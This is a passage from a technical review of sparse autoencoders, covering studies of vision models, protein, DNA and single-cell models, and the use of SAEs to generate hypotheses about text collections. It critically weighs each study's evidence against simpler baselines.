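Vision researchers have also studied why SAEs give inconsistent results. Training an SAE twice on the same activations can produce two different dictionaries, and a latent that appears in only one of them is weak evidence about which concepts the model uses. One possible cause of the inconsistency is that an ordinary SAE can learn directions that don't resemble any real activation. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Given the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), an archetypal SAE could learn (1, 3), which is a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second, but not (−1, 2). This leaves less room for two training runs to differ.

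*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different source of inconsistency. Each type of SAE can isolate only concepts whose activations are arranged in certain ways. In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, as it is in a JumpReLU SAE, a variant that gives each latent its own cut-off. Suppose three concepts have activations at (0.6, 0.8), (1.8, 2.4) and (3, 4), which lie on one line. No flat boundary can separate the middle concept from both of the others, so any latent that is active on it must also be active on at least one of them.

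A TopK SAE has trouble with this example too. The three activations point in the same direction and differ only in length. Without offsets, every latent's score grows in proportion to the length, so the same latents have the highest scores for all three concepts. A TopK SAE also uses the same number of latents for every input, even though some concepts vary along many more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues created five artificial concepts with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of the variance in a concept only when k was larger than that concept's number of dimensions.

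They designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which each latent has a prototype, a point in the space of activations. The encoder calculates

z = sparsemax(−λd)

where d lists the squared distances from the activation to the prototypes and λ is a constant. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to 1. With prototypes at the three points above and λ = 1, the activation (1.8, 2.4) has distances of 4, 0 and 4. The scores are −4, 0 and −4, and sparsemax turns them into 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle latent is active. An activation halfway between the second and third prototypes would activate both of their latents at 0.5. The number of active latents can therefore change with the input.

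In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 for both an easy concept and one that no flat boundary could isolate. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs also scored perfectly on the easy concept but never got above 0.5 on the other. Hindupur and colleagues then trained all four types of SAE on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes most closely, and a few matched perfectly, including those for French horns and petrol pumps.

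The DINOv2 test was small. The SAEs had only 200 latents, fewer than the number of entries in the activations they reconstructed, and the ten classes never overlap. Hindupur and colleagues also compared SpaDE only with other SAEs, and they don't claim it is the best design for every purpose. They argue more broadly that researchers who find no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because another type of SAE might have a latent for it. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), their summary of the work, adds that comparing SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity doesn't reveal this problem.

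On this account, some of the poor results with language models could come from using the wrong type of SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant differences in probing performance between eight SAE designs, which makes this explanation less likely, but they did not test SpaDE.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) used sparsemax in another new SAE design, described in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, and trained it on CLIP. They tested how well CLIP could classify images from 11 collections using only the most active latents, and compared the results with those from other SAEs and from CLIP's original activations. They also trained their SAE on GPT-2, a small language model, where its reconstruction error with 3,072 latents was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for a TopK SAE. But results on SAEBench had shown that better reconstruction doesn't always make an SAE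 more useful.

### Comparing latents with human labels

Researchers often judge vision SAEs by looking at examples or by indirect scores. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders learn monosemantic features in vision-language models*, proposed scoring a latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, averaged this score over all the latents in an SAE and found that it hardly distinguished a trained SAE from one with random weights. Pach and colleagues had designed the score for single latents, not whole SAEs.

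In June 2026 Klotz and colleagues published a more direct test, comparing latents with concepts that people had labelled. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 labelled object types. They trained four types of SAE on whole-image activations from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents.

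Since an SAE may split one concept among several latents, they counted up to three latents together as one detector. Suppose the first four of five images show a striped belly. One latent is active on images 1 and 2, and another on images 3, 4 and 5. Alone, the first latent has an F1 of 0.67 and the second 0.57. If activity in either latent counts as a detection, the pair detects all four striped bellies with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.89. In their tests, groups of latents consistently did better than single ones.

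Even so, every type of SAE scored well below a linear probe trained on the same activations, as SAEs had on language models. ConceptScope's main tests did not include this comparison. CLIP's activations contained information about the attributes that neither single latents nor small groups of them captured, and scores levelled off after about three latents.

Some latents tracked a concept close to, but not the same as, the labelled one. The best match for "sports ball" was most active on pictures of tennis, including one with no visible ball. The latents that best matched orange upperparts on a bird were also active when the orange was on its underside. For purple underparts, which are rare in the collection, none of the four images with the highest activity showed them.

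The test was strict in counting any activity above zero as a detection. Choi and Lim had tuned a threshold for each latent, which can filter out faint, irrelevant activity. The labels also contain mistakes, such as a bird with a clearly striped breast labelled as having no stripes there, but the linear probes used the same labels.

A latent can match a label for the wrong reason, for instance by tracking a background that often appears with the object. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make more than 5,000 pairs of pictures meant to differ in only one attribute or object. They measured how often the latents for an added attribute switched on and those for a removed one switched off.

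Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test. On the bird pictures, TopK SAEs trained on CLIP matched the labels better as they grew, up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. However, they trained their SAEs only on the training images in CUB or COCO, and two of the four types became worse at reconstructing unseen bird pictures as their dictionaries grew. The largest dictionaries may have been too big for the number of photographs, in which case SAEs trained on a much larger collection, such as ImageNet, might benefit from more latents.

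## What have biologists found with them?

Biologists have trained SAEs on models of proteins, DNA and gene activity. Many of the latents match entries in biological databases, and a few have exposed gaps in those databases. Predictors built on latents have done about as well as predictors built on raw activations, and sometimes slightly better. There is much less evidence that SAEs have revealed new biology. Most of the latents that researchers can explain correspond to things biologists already knew, and most studies that propose something new don't include experiments to test it.

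### What the models learn from

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. Most of these studies use ESM-2, whose developers trained it by hiding about 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and having it predict them from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). They gave it no information about what any protein does or what shape it folds into. The model produces one activation per amino acid at every layer.

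A single-cell foundation model learns from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells and scGPT on about 33 million. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT also receives the activity levels. Both learn to predict some of a cell's genes from the others, and both have one activation per gene.

Latents in a protein model could teach biologists about proteins as well as about the model, because nobody can read an amino acid sequence the way people read a sentence or look at a photograph. A latent for tennis balls in an image model, by contrast, teaches researchers nothing about tennis balls. Evolution tends to preserve the parts of a protein that matter, so a model that predicts hidden amino acids well must have picked up patterns related to function. Some of those patterns may be unknown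 to biologists, who could find them by studying the model. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, call this "studying the model to study the biology".

Earlier research suggests that protein language models mostly memorise common sequence patterns and pairs of positions that change together over evolution, without learning the physics of folding. If so, many latents may just reflect which proteins are related, which biologists can already learn from good tools for comparing sequences.

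### Matching latents to a protein database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents each on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and 320-dimensional activations. To find out what the latents tracked, the researchers used Swiss-Prot, a database that marks binding sites, structural motifs and other regions within proteins. They used F1 to score every latent against each of 433 kinds of annotation across 50,000 proteins.

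They changed the usual definition of recall, because latents were often much more specific than the annotations:

precision = flagged amino acids inside an annotated region / all flagged amino acids

recall = annotated regions with at least one flagged amino acid / all annotated regions

One latent was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase, a type of enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. It was never active outside the annotated region, but that region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the latent's ordinary recall was 0.011 and its F1 would have been about 0.02. Under the new definition, both scores are 1. The change is sensible if the aim is to find out what a latent responds to, but it means a latent can score perfectly without showing where a region begins or ends.

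Simon and Zou counted a latent or neuron as matching a Swiss-Prot annotation if its F1 score was above 0.5 on each of two separate halves of the proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The latents covered up to 143 kinds of annotation, and the neurons covered 15. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model, no latents matched the annotations, so the matches depended on what the model had learned.

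Most of the 55-fold difference between latents and neurons comes from the size of the dictionary, because each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. The 46 neurons are 14% of 320, and the 2,548 latents are 25% of 10,240. Simon and Zou may also have counted some latents twice, because their method counts pairs of latent and annotation, and they write elsewhere that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the latents. The increase from 15 to 143 kinds of annotation is better evidence, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each one.

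InterPLM is good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. It didn't train a linear probe for each annotation, so it doesn't show that latents are the best way to find an annotated region. Klotz and colleagues found that probes detected labelled attributes in bird photographs much better than latents did, and the same could be true of binding sites.

For latents without a match, Simon and Zou used auto-interpretation, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each description from the database records of 40 proteins that activated the latent to different degrees. Across 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual peak activity on other proteins was 0.72. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the much lower scores Cunningham and colleagues reported for language models. Claude could also see the new proteins' database records when making its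 predictions, so a high score may mean only that the latent follows something those records already describe.

Simon and Zou tested a few latents by steering. In collagen, a protein in skin and bone, every third amino acid is glycine, and three latents were active on glycines in that pattern. Raising them on a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Raising latents that responded to glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. This shows that the model used the three latents, or something close to them, to continue the pattern. Simon and Zou chose this pattern because it was simple enough to check, and they expected more complex biological concepts to be much harder to steer.

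### Protein families, location and heat

Adams and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a larger, 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They found many latents for a protein's local structure, some of them surprisingly narrow. For example, alpha helices, a common spiral shape, had separate latents for the start of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein, and for helices above a certain length.

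Many other latents were specific to one protein family. One was strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down certain antibiotics, but barely active on similar helices in other proteins. Adams and colleagues called a latent family-specific if its activity predicted family membership with an F1 score above 0.7. Lowering k or enlarging the dictionary made these latents more common, so their number depends partly on the SAE's settings. Their existence still supports the view that ESM-2 relies heavily on recognising related proteins.

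The more original part of the study linked latents to properties of whole proteins instead of annotated regions. The researchers averaged each latent's activity over a protein, trained a linear probe on the averages, and examined the latents with the largest weights. For predicting whether a protein ends up in the cell nucleus, several of the top latents responded to nuclear localisation signals, the short sequences that get a protein carried there. For proteins that leave the cell, the top latents responded to signal peptides, which help direct proteins out. For heat stability, the probes relied mostly on how common certain amino acids were. Previous research had found that larger protein models are no better at this task, and Adams and colleagues' result may explain why, since counting amino acids doesn't take a large model.

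The method can suggest a role for a latent that no database explains. One latent that helped predict whether a protein sits in a membrane was active on runs of the amino acid alanine, and nobody knew why. Adams and colleagues thought it might reflect an undiscovered mechanism, biased data, or a flaw in the SAE or in ESM-2. Bias is a reasonable concern, because another of their latents predicted disordered regions simply by being active at the start of the chain, where many proteins are disordered. That latent resembles the question-mark latent that Google DeepMind found in its harmful-prompt data.

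Adams and colleagues argue that if nuclear localisation signals had been unknown, their probe would have given a strong hypothesis about them. That is plausible, but it's easier to notice the right latents when the answer is already known. The researchers chose which layers to discuss partly by how interpretable the latents were. Someone looking for an unknown signal would have to decide which of many puzzling latents were worth months of laboratory work.

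A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Onkar Gujral and Bonnie Berger trained SAEs and transcoders on protein language models and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2025. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the group gave Claude the latents' activity and each protein's known family, function and location in the cell, and had it describe what each latent tracked. The latents most often tracked protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. MIT News calls the study the first to use SAEs on protein language models, although the InterPLM preprint had appeared in November 2024.

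Gujral said that once the models became much more powerful, researchers might learn new biology from them. James Fraser, a biophysicist who wasn't involved in the work, found it interesting but questioned how practical it was. In Lius's article *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, he worried about using one AI system to interpret another and then needing a third to interpret the result, and said it was very hard to work out what the latents reveal.

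### An atlas of two single-cell models

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the most extensive SAE study of gene activity models. Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation had entries, with 32 active at a time. After excluding dead latents, 82,525 remained for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

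To annotate a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active, checked them against five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation, and used a statistical test to compare the overlap with that expected from a random set of genes. If a pathway includes 100 of 20,000 genes, for example, a random set of 20 would contain 0.1 of them on average and would have about a three in a million chance of containing four or more. A latent with four of the pathway's genes in its top 20 would be a likely match. After correcting for the large number of tests, Kendiukhov found at least one match for 52% of the latents in Geneformer and 31% of those in scGPT, with individual layers ranging from 29% to 59%. One latent's top genes were all involved in cell division, and another's were all involved in copying and repairing DNA.

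These matches are easier to get than they seem, because genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells. A latent that only grouped genes by when they are active would often pass the test, even if the model had learned nothing about how the genes work together. A much simpler method might pass too, such as choosing a gene and listing the 19 others whose activity most closely follows it from cell to cell. Kendiukhov's main results don't include a comparison with such a method, so co-expression (genes being active together) could account for most of the annotations. That seems compatible with his conclusion that the models have learned which genes are active together and which belong to the same pathway, but little about which genes control others.

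#### Are 99.8% of the latents invisible to SVD?

Kendiukhov also claims that 99.8% of Geneformer's latents are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions, or axes, along which activations vary most. SVD can produce 1,152 axes per layer, one for each entry in Geneformer's activations, but Kendiukhov used only the first 50. He counted a latent as aligned with SVD if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of those axes, and only 189 of the 82,525 latents did.

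Very few latents could have reached the cosine of 0.7 needed to match an axis. If latents are at right angles to each other, the squares of their cosines with any one axis add up to at most 1. Each match adds at least 0.49, so an axis can match two latents but not three. Kendiukhov's latents are close to right angles, with an average cosine of 0.03 to 0.04, so 50 axes could match only about 100 of the 4,608 latents in a layer. The other 98% or so would have counted as invisible whatever the SAE had learned.

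The observed 0.2% is still well below that limit of about 2%, so the latents do differ from the main axes. Linear methods can still detect them, because each latent is a direction in the same 1,152-dimensional space. The full set of SVD axes covers that space, and a linear probe can read any direction in it. Kendiukhov makes a stronger claim in his post *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, writing that somebody using PCA, a close relative of SVD, would see 0.2% of the model's structure. But he also measured that the first 50 axes capture 31–38% of the variance.

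Kendiukhov also describes the model as storing at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times. But 82,525 is the total number of latents across 18 layers, and each layer has its own activation with 1,152 entries. Within one layer the ratio is four, because before training he set the dictionary to four times the size of the activation.

#### Turning genes down

Two further experiments tested what the latents do. In one, Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated latents in Geneformer's layer 11 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The median latent affected the genes in its annotation 2.36 times as much as other genes, and 60% of the latents had a ratio above 2. The test's design probably explains part of this difference, because each annotation came from the genes on which the latent was most active, and zeroing a latent has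 no direct effect at genes where it was already inactive. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so the typical latent did not affect its annotated genes more than others. However, Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' real activity levels for scGPT and used the same value for every gene, which may have hidden an effect.

The other experiment was a much harder test, because it compared the latents with the results of changing genes in living cells. Researchers had previously used CRISPRi, which turns down a chosen gene, on thousands of genes in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov selected 100 of those genes, including 48 for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A database called TRRUST lists many of the genes each transcription factor controls. For each of the 100 genes, he ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and looked for latents whose activity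 differed from that in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, he then checked whether those latents tended to represent the genes it controls.

For 92 of the 100 genes, turning the gene down changed the activity of at least one of Geneformer's latents. But the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or about 6%, below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

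The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they had been trained only on K562 cells. Kendiukhov therefore trained new ones on a mixture that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. In the best of the four layers he tested, 5 of the 48 transcription factors (about 10%) passed. None of the three that had passed before was among them, which suggests that many of the successes were due to chance.

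The evidence supports the conclusion that these latents contain little information about gene regulation. Kendiukhov goes further and concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the SAEs. But an SAE can lack a latent for something the model represents, as Hindupur and colleagues showed in vision models, and retraining the same type of SAE on other cells doesn't rule this out. A linear probe on Geneformer's raw activations would have been a better check. It would also help to know whether the known targets changed noticeably in the 20 treated cells, because if they hadn't, no model could have passed. The test was also limited because on average only 2.5 latents responded to each gene, and TRRUST lists only some of the real targets. An earlier study of attention, the part of a model that moves information between genes, gives Kendiukhov's conclusion some support. It also found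 co-expression but no additional information about regulation in Geneformer and scGPT.

The atlas is most useful as a warning about annotations. Half of Geneformer's latents passed a test that co-expression could satisfy, but they almost never passed one that required information about cause and effect.

### Latents against raw activations

Some biologists have run the kind of comparison that led Google DeepMind to cut back on SAEs. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE latents and on raw activations for four tasks: predicting local structure, location in the cell, heat stability, and whether hamster cells could produce a given human protein. The two kinds of probe did about equally well in every layer, though for local structure the latents did better in most layers. The latent probes could use every latent, whereas the sparse probes that did poorly in Google DeepMind's test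 could use only a few. The results therefore show that the SAE preserved the useful information, but not that a few latents were enough.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) tested whether SAEs help predict how well a protein works from few labelled examples, a task where they might have an advantage. Protein engineers often have only a few dozen such examples because the measurements are slow and expensive to make. The study used six datasets of laboratory measurements covering five proteins, including one that glows green and one that binds antibodies. Each dataset records how well thousands of altered versions of a protein work. The researchers trained probes on 8 to 384 of these versions and used the probes to rank others.

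The following table shows the rank correlations between predicted and measured results, averaged over the six collections, when the researchers chose the training examples at random. The last column is for a probe on ESM-2's output scores for each amino acid.

| Labelled examples | SAE latents | Raw activations | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
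| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The latents scored slightly higher than the raw activations at every size. Much of the lead came from the glowing protein, where the latents scored 0.38 with 24 examples and the raw activations scored 0.26. On the other five collections, the difference with 24 examples was at most 0.05. Tsui and colleagues also ran harder tests, such as training on single mutations and predicting the effects of combinations. Across all the tests, the SAE did better in 58% of cases.

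SAEs did better here than on language models, where Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit even with as few as two training examples. One difference is that Tsui and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each protein on sequences from its natural relatives. The SAE's latents may capture the main ways those relatives vary, which would help when labels are scarce. PCA on the same sequences might do this too, and would be an easy baseline to add.

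The clearest comparison on DNA involves prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. The developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, reported a latent that was active on prophages across many kinds of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that single latent as a detector. It scored 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a neural network classifier that used Evo 2 scored 0.680. In some genomes the latent was clearly active on the prophages, but in others it was active in the wrong places or noisy throughout. It's impressive that one latent came so close to a trained classifier, though someone who needs to find prophages would still use the classifier.

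Some of the most ambitious work lacks such comparisons. In 2026 the non-profit research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a newer family of protein models, along with SAEs for it. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes 16,384 latents, which range from local structure to the chemistry of enzymes. An automated system wrote a description of each one, and Biohub used the latents to organise a searchable atlas of proteins. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the latents to predict which of 161 classes a microbial enzyme belongs to, with a simple classifier trained on 3,894 enzymes and tested on 974 others. BLASTp, the standard tool for this job, finds the most similar known sequence and copies its label.

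| Method | First guess correct | Correct in five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting three-letter sequences | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| Latents, active or not | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Latents, with activity levels added | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found nothing similar for 123 of the test enzymes. When it did find a match, its top prediction was right about 92% of the time, so biologists have no reason to replace it for those enzymes. For the other 123, a classifier using only which latents were active had the correct class among its top five predictions 62% of the time. Hu and colleagues also removed whole classes from the training data and predicted only which of seven broad types of reaction was involved. Predictions from the latents were right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for three-letter sequences and 14% for random guessing.

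Hu and colleagues didn't train the same classifier on ESMC's raw activations. Their results show that ESMC encodes a lot of information about enzymes, but without that comparison, the SAE may have added nothing to the accuracy. It did make the predictions easier to explain. For instance, the latent most closely associated with enzymes that use water to split molecules has a description that matches the well-known chemistry of their active site. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that SAE probes can be useful even when they don't improve accuracy, if somebody needs to know what a prediction depends on.

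### Missing annotations and laboratory evidence

The best-documented finds in InterPLM are missing annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. One latent was active on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix annotation. Simon and Zou found a Nudix pattern listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database. They found a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes in the same way. Another latent pointed to possible binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium in certain bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou wrote that these needed further validation.

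The two confirmed cases show that a latent's apparent mistakes are worth checking, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with grammar labels. But another database had already recorded both patterns, so biologists knew about them even though Swiss-Prot lacked them. The proposed binding sites would be new if they proved correct.

Some studies compare latents with experiments that other scientists have done. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that change one amino acid and counted the positions at which each one switched off a latent matched to a known function. The higher the count, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory measurements. The researchers hadn't trained the SAE on those measurements, so the agreement is evidence that these latents track something important to the protein. It doesn't show that they predict damage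 better than ESM-2 does without an SAE.

Tsui and colleagues came closest to testing new designs. They trained a probe on 24 examples, increased the activations of the most predictive latents, and used ESM-2 to generate an altered protein. For five of their six collections, they used another neural network to estimate how well the designs would work. For the sixth, earlier experimenters had measured every combination of amino acids at four positions in the antibody-binding protein, so each design already had a measured result.

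| Design method | Average of 50 designs | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Raising SAE latents | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| Search guided by a probe on raw activations | 0.08 | 1.69 |
| Random mutations | 0.33 | 3.61 |

The SAE designs were about twice as good on average as those made by random mutation, though the best random design was almost as good as the best SAE design. The search guided by raw activations did worse on average than random mutation, so beating it on this protein is only weak evidence for the SAE. That search also changed the sequence differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the SAE's advantage came from the latents.

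New experiments that start from an unexplained latent would be stronger evidence. Adams and colleagues call testing such hypotheses a key next step. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that might be enzymes and have not yet been tested in experiments, but they found these by searching existing annotations for keywords, not with latents. Biohub has also tested proteins in the laboratory. Latent Space's account of an interview with Biohub's head of science describes experiments on proteins that the ESM models had designed, and presents SAEs as a separate way to learn from the models.

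Researchers have also extended SAEs to models that predict a protein's shape. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which the structure predictor ESMFold relies on, and *PairSAE* (2026) applies them to models that predict how proteins fold together with the molecules they bind. *ProtSAE* (2025) changes the method itself by using existing annotations during training to keep different concepts in separate latents. This may make the latents easier to name, but it also steers them towards what biologists have already described.

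## What do applied machine-learning groups use them for?

Applied machine-learning groups mostly use SAEs to study collections of text, and occasionally to run part of a product. They seldom need to know how the underlying model works. If a latent leads a social scientist to a pattern that holds in new data, it doesn't matter whether the model relies on that latent. Checking a pattern also takes much less work than in biology, because a language model can mark which of thousands of texts fit a description.

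### Generating hypotheses about headlines

HypotheSAEs is a method that suggests which properties of a text go with an outcome, such as more clicks. Researchers normally start with an idea, for example that negative words attract readers, and then test it, but HypotheSAEs also supplies the ideas. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried the method on headline tests from the website Upworthy, which used to show each visitor one of several headlines for the same article at random.

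The method starts from text embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, in this case 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already trained SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of 425,000 papers in astrophysics and computer science. Movva and colleagues trained a small TopK SAE on embeddings of the texts they wanted to study, so that its latents would describe that collection instead of language in general. They used 288 latents for headlines and 4,096 for speeches in the US Congress.

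Next, a regression predicts the outcome from the latents. An L1 penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights. For Upworthy, they paired each article's most and least clicked headlines and gave the regression the difference in each latent's value between the two.

GPT-4o then names each of the 20 latents. It receives ten texts on which the latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and writes a description that fits only the first group. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best separates the two groups on a larger sample.

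The last step tests the descriptions on held-out texts without using the SAE. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, reads each text and marks which descriptions fit. A description counts as a successful hypothesis if it helps predict the outcome in a regression that includes all 20, at a significance threshold of 0.0025 to allow for 20 tests. For headlines, 15 of the 20 passed. Headlines that referred to being surprised or shocked got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a direct question or mentioned environmental problems got fewer.

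Movva and colleagues also prove that a good description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive:

S(concept) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

For a concept, S is the gap in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without the concept. For a latent, it is the same gap between texts on which the latent is active and inactive. The description's precision and recall measure how well it matches the latent, and m is the lower of the two. The share of texts without the concept and the share on which the latent is inactive are usually both close to 1, and q is the lower share. If S is 0.30 for the latent, m is 0.91 and q is 0.9, then δ is 0.1 and S for the concept must be at least 0.20.

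In practice the guarantee is weak. For restaurant reviews, the best of ten descriptions for each latent had a median F1 of 0.79. At that F1, m can't be above 0.79, so δ is at least 0.21, and the largest gap for any headline hypothesis was only 0.26. The evidence for a hypothesis therefore has to come from the held-out test. Descriptions still matter, because using the worst of the ten instead of the best lowered the share of variation in ratings that the hypotheses explained from 76% to 61%.

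### Scores and costs against rival methods

Movva and colleagues also tried alternatives to SAEs. BERTopic clusters the texts' embeddings into topics, which a language model then names. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then prompts it again with the examples those hypotheses get wrong. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name the network's units.

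Each cell in the three middle columns gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20, then a measure of how well all 20 together predict the outcome. The measure is AUROC for headlines and congressional speakers' party, and the share of variation explained for restaurant ratings.

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Time and cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15; 0.69 | 15; 0.76 | 15; 0.70 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
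| BERTopic | 1; 0.62 | 12; 0.65 | 10; 0.64 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5; 0.66 | 11; 0.58 | 8; 0.65 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3; 0.65 | 12; 0.78 | 5; 0.68 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found 45 significant hypotheses across the three collections, compared with 24 for the next best method. It also cost far less than the two methods that rely most on language models, even though those two used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches. They run a language model on every training text they use, while HypotheSAEs needs one only to name the latents and check the names. Without the step that compares three descriptions, HypotheSAEs cost $0.15 and still found 14 significant hypotheses for speeches.

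HypotheSAEs' lead in prediction was much smaller, and HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better. But some of HypoGeniC's hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, do little more than restate the rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific hypotheses, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices, though six of its 15 significant hypotheses for reviews were about rude staff or bad service. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even small differences can be statistically significant.

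The comparison with HypoGeniC wasn't quite even, because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o. Both GPT models are now old. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) uses one language-model agent to propose hypotheses and another to test them with code and statistics. The second agent's instructions include controlling for confounds, meaning other differences between the texts that could explain a pattern.

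Movva and colleagues also ran a test on texts that people had already sorted by topic, so they knew the right answers. When the task was to recover five topics from Wikipedia articles, HypotheSAEs had an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two. On congressional bills, it scored 0.67, barely ahead of BERTopic's 0.65.

Each of these rival methods differs from HypotheSAEs in several ways, so the comparisons do not establish whether the SAE itself is necessary. The closest test is a method that selects entries of the embedding directly and names those, and Peng and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs outperformed it too. This agrees with evidence from protein models that latents are easier to name than neurons.

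The embeddings are the better choice if prediction is the only goal. On headlines, AUROC fell by 0.08 when the researchers replaced the embeddings with all the SAE's latents, before they had selected or named any. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it on. On reviews, accuracy fell little until the naming step, and on speeches it fell only when the researchers cut 4,096 latents to 20.

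### Are the hypotheses new, and are they true?

Economists had already studied the same speeches by listing 300 phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the hypotheses remained significant alongside the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to understand than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, and the matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies.

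Some real patterns are uninteresting. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine request in the Senate. Republicans controlled the Senate at the time, so this probably reflects who was running the Senate more than what the parties believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this problem by letting researchers hold chosen circumstances constant when they select latents, but this helps only if they think of the right circumstance.

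The headline results have a similar weakness. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a difference in clicks between two headlines must come from the headlines or from chance. But two headlines usually differ in many ways, and one that mentions surprise may also be shorter or promise a video. To find out whether surprise itself attracts readers, somebody would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise and test them on new visitors.

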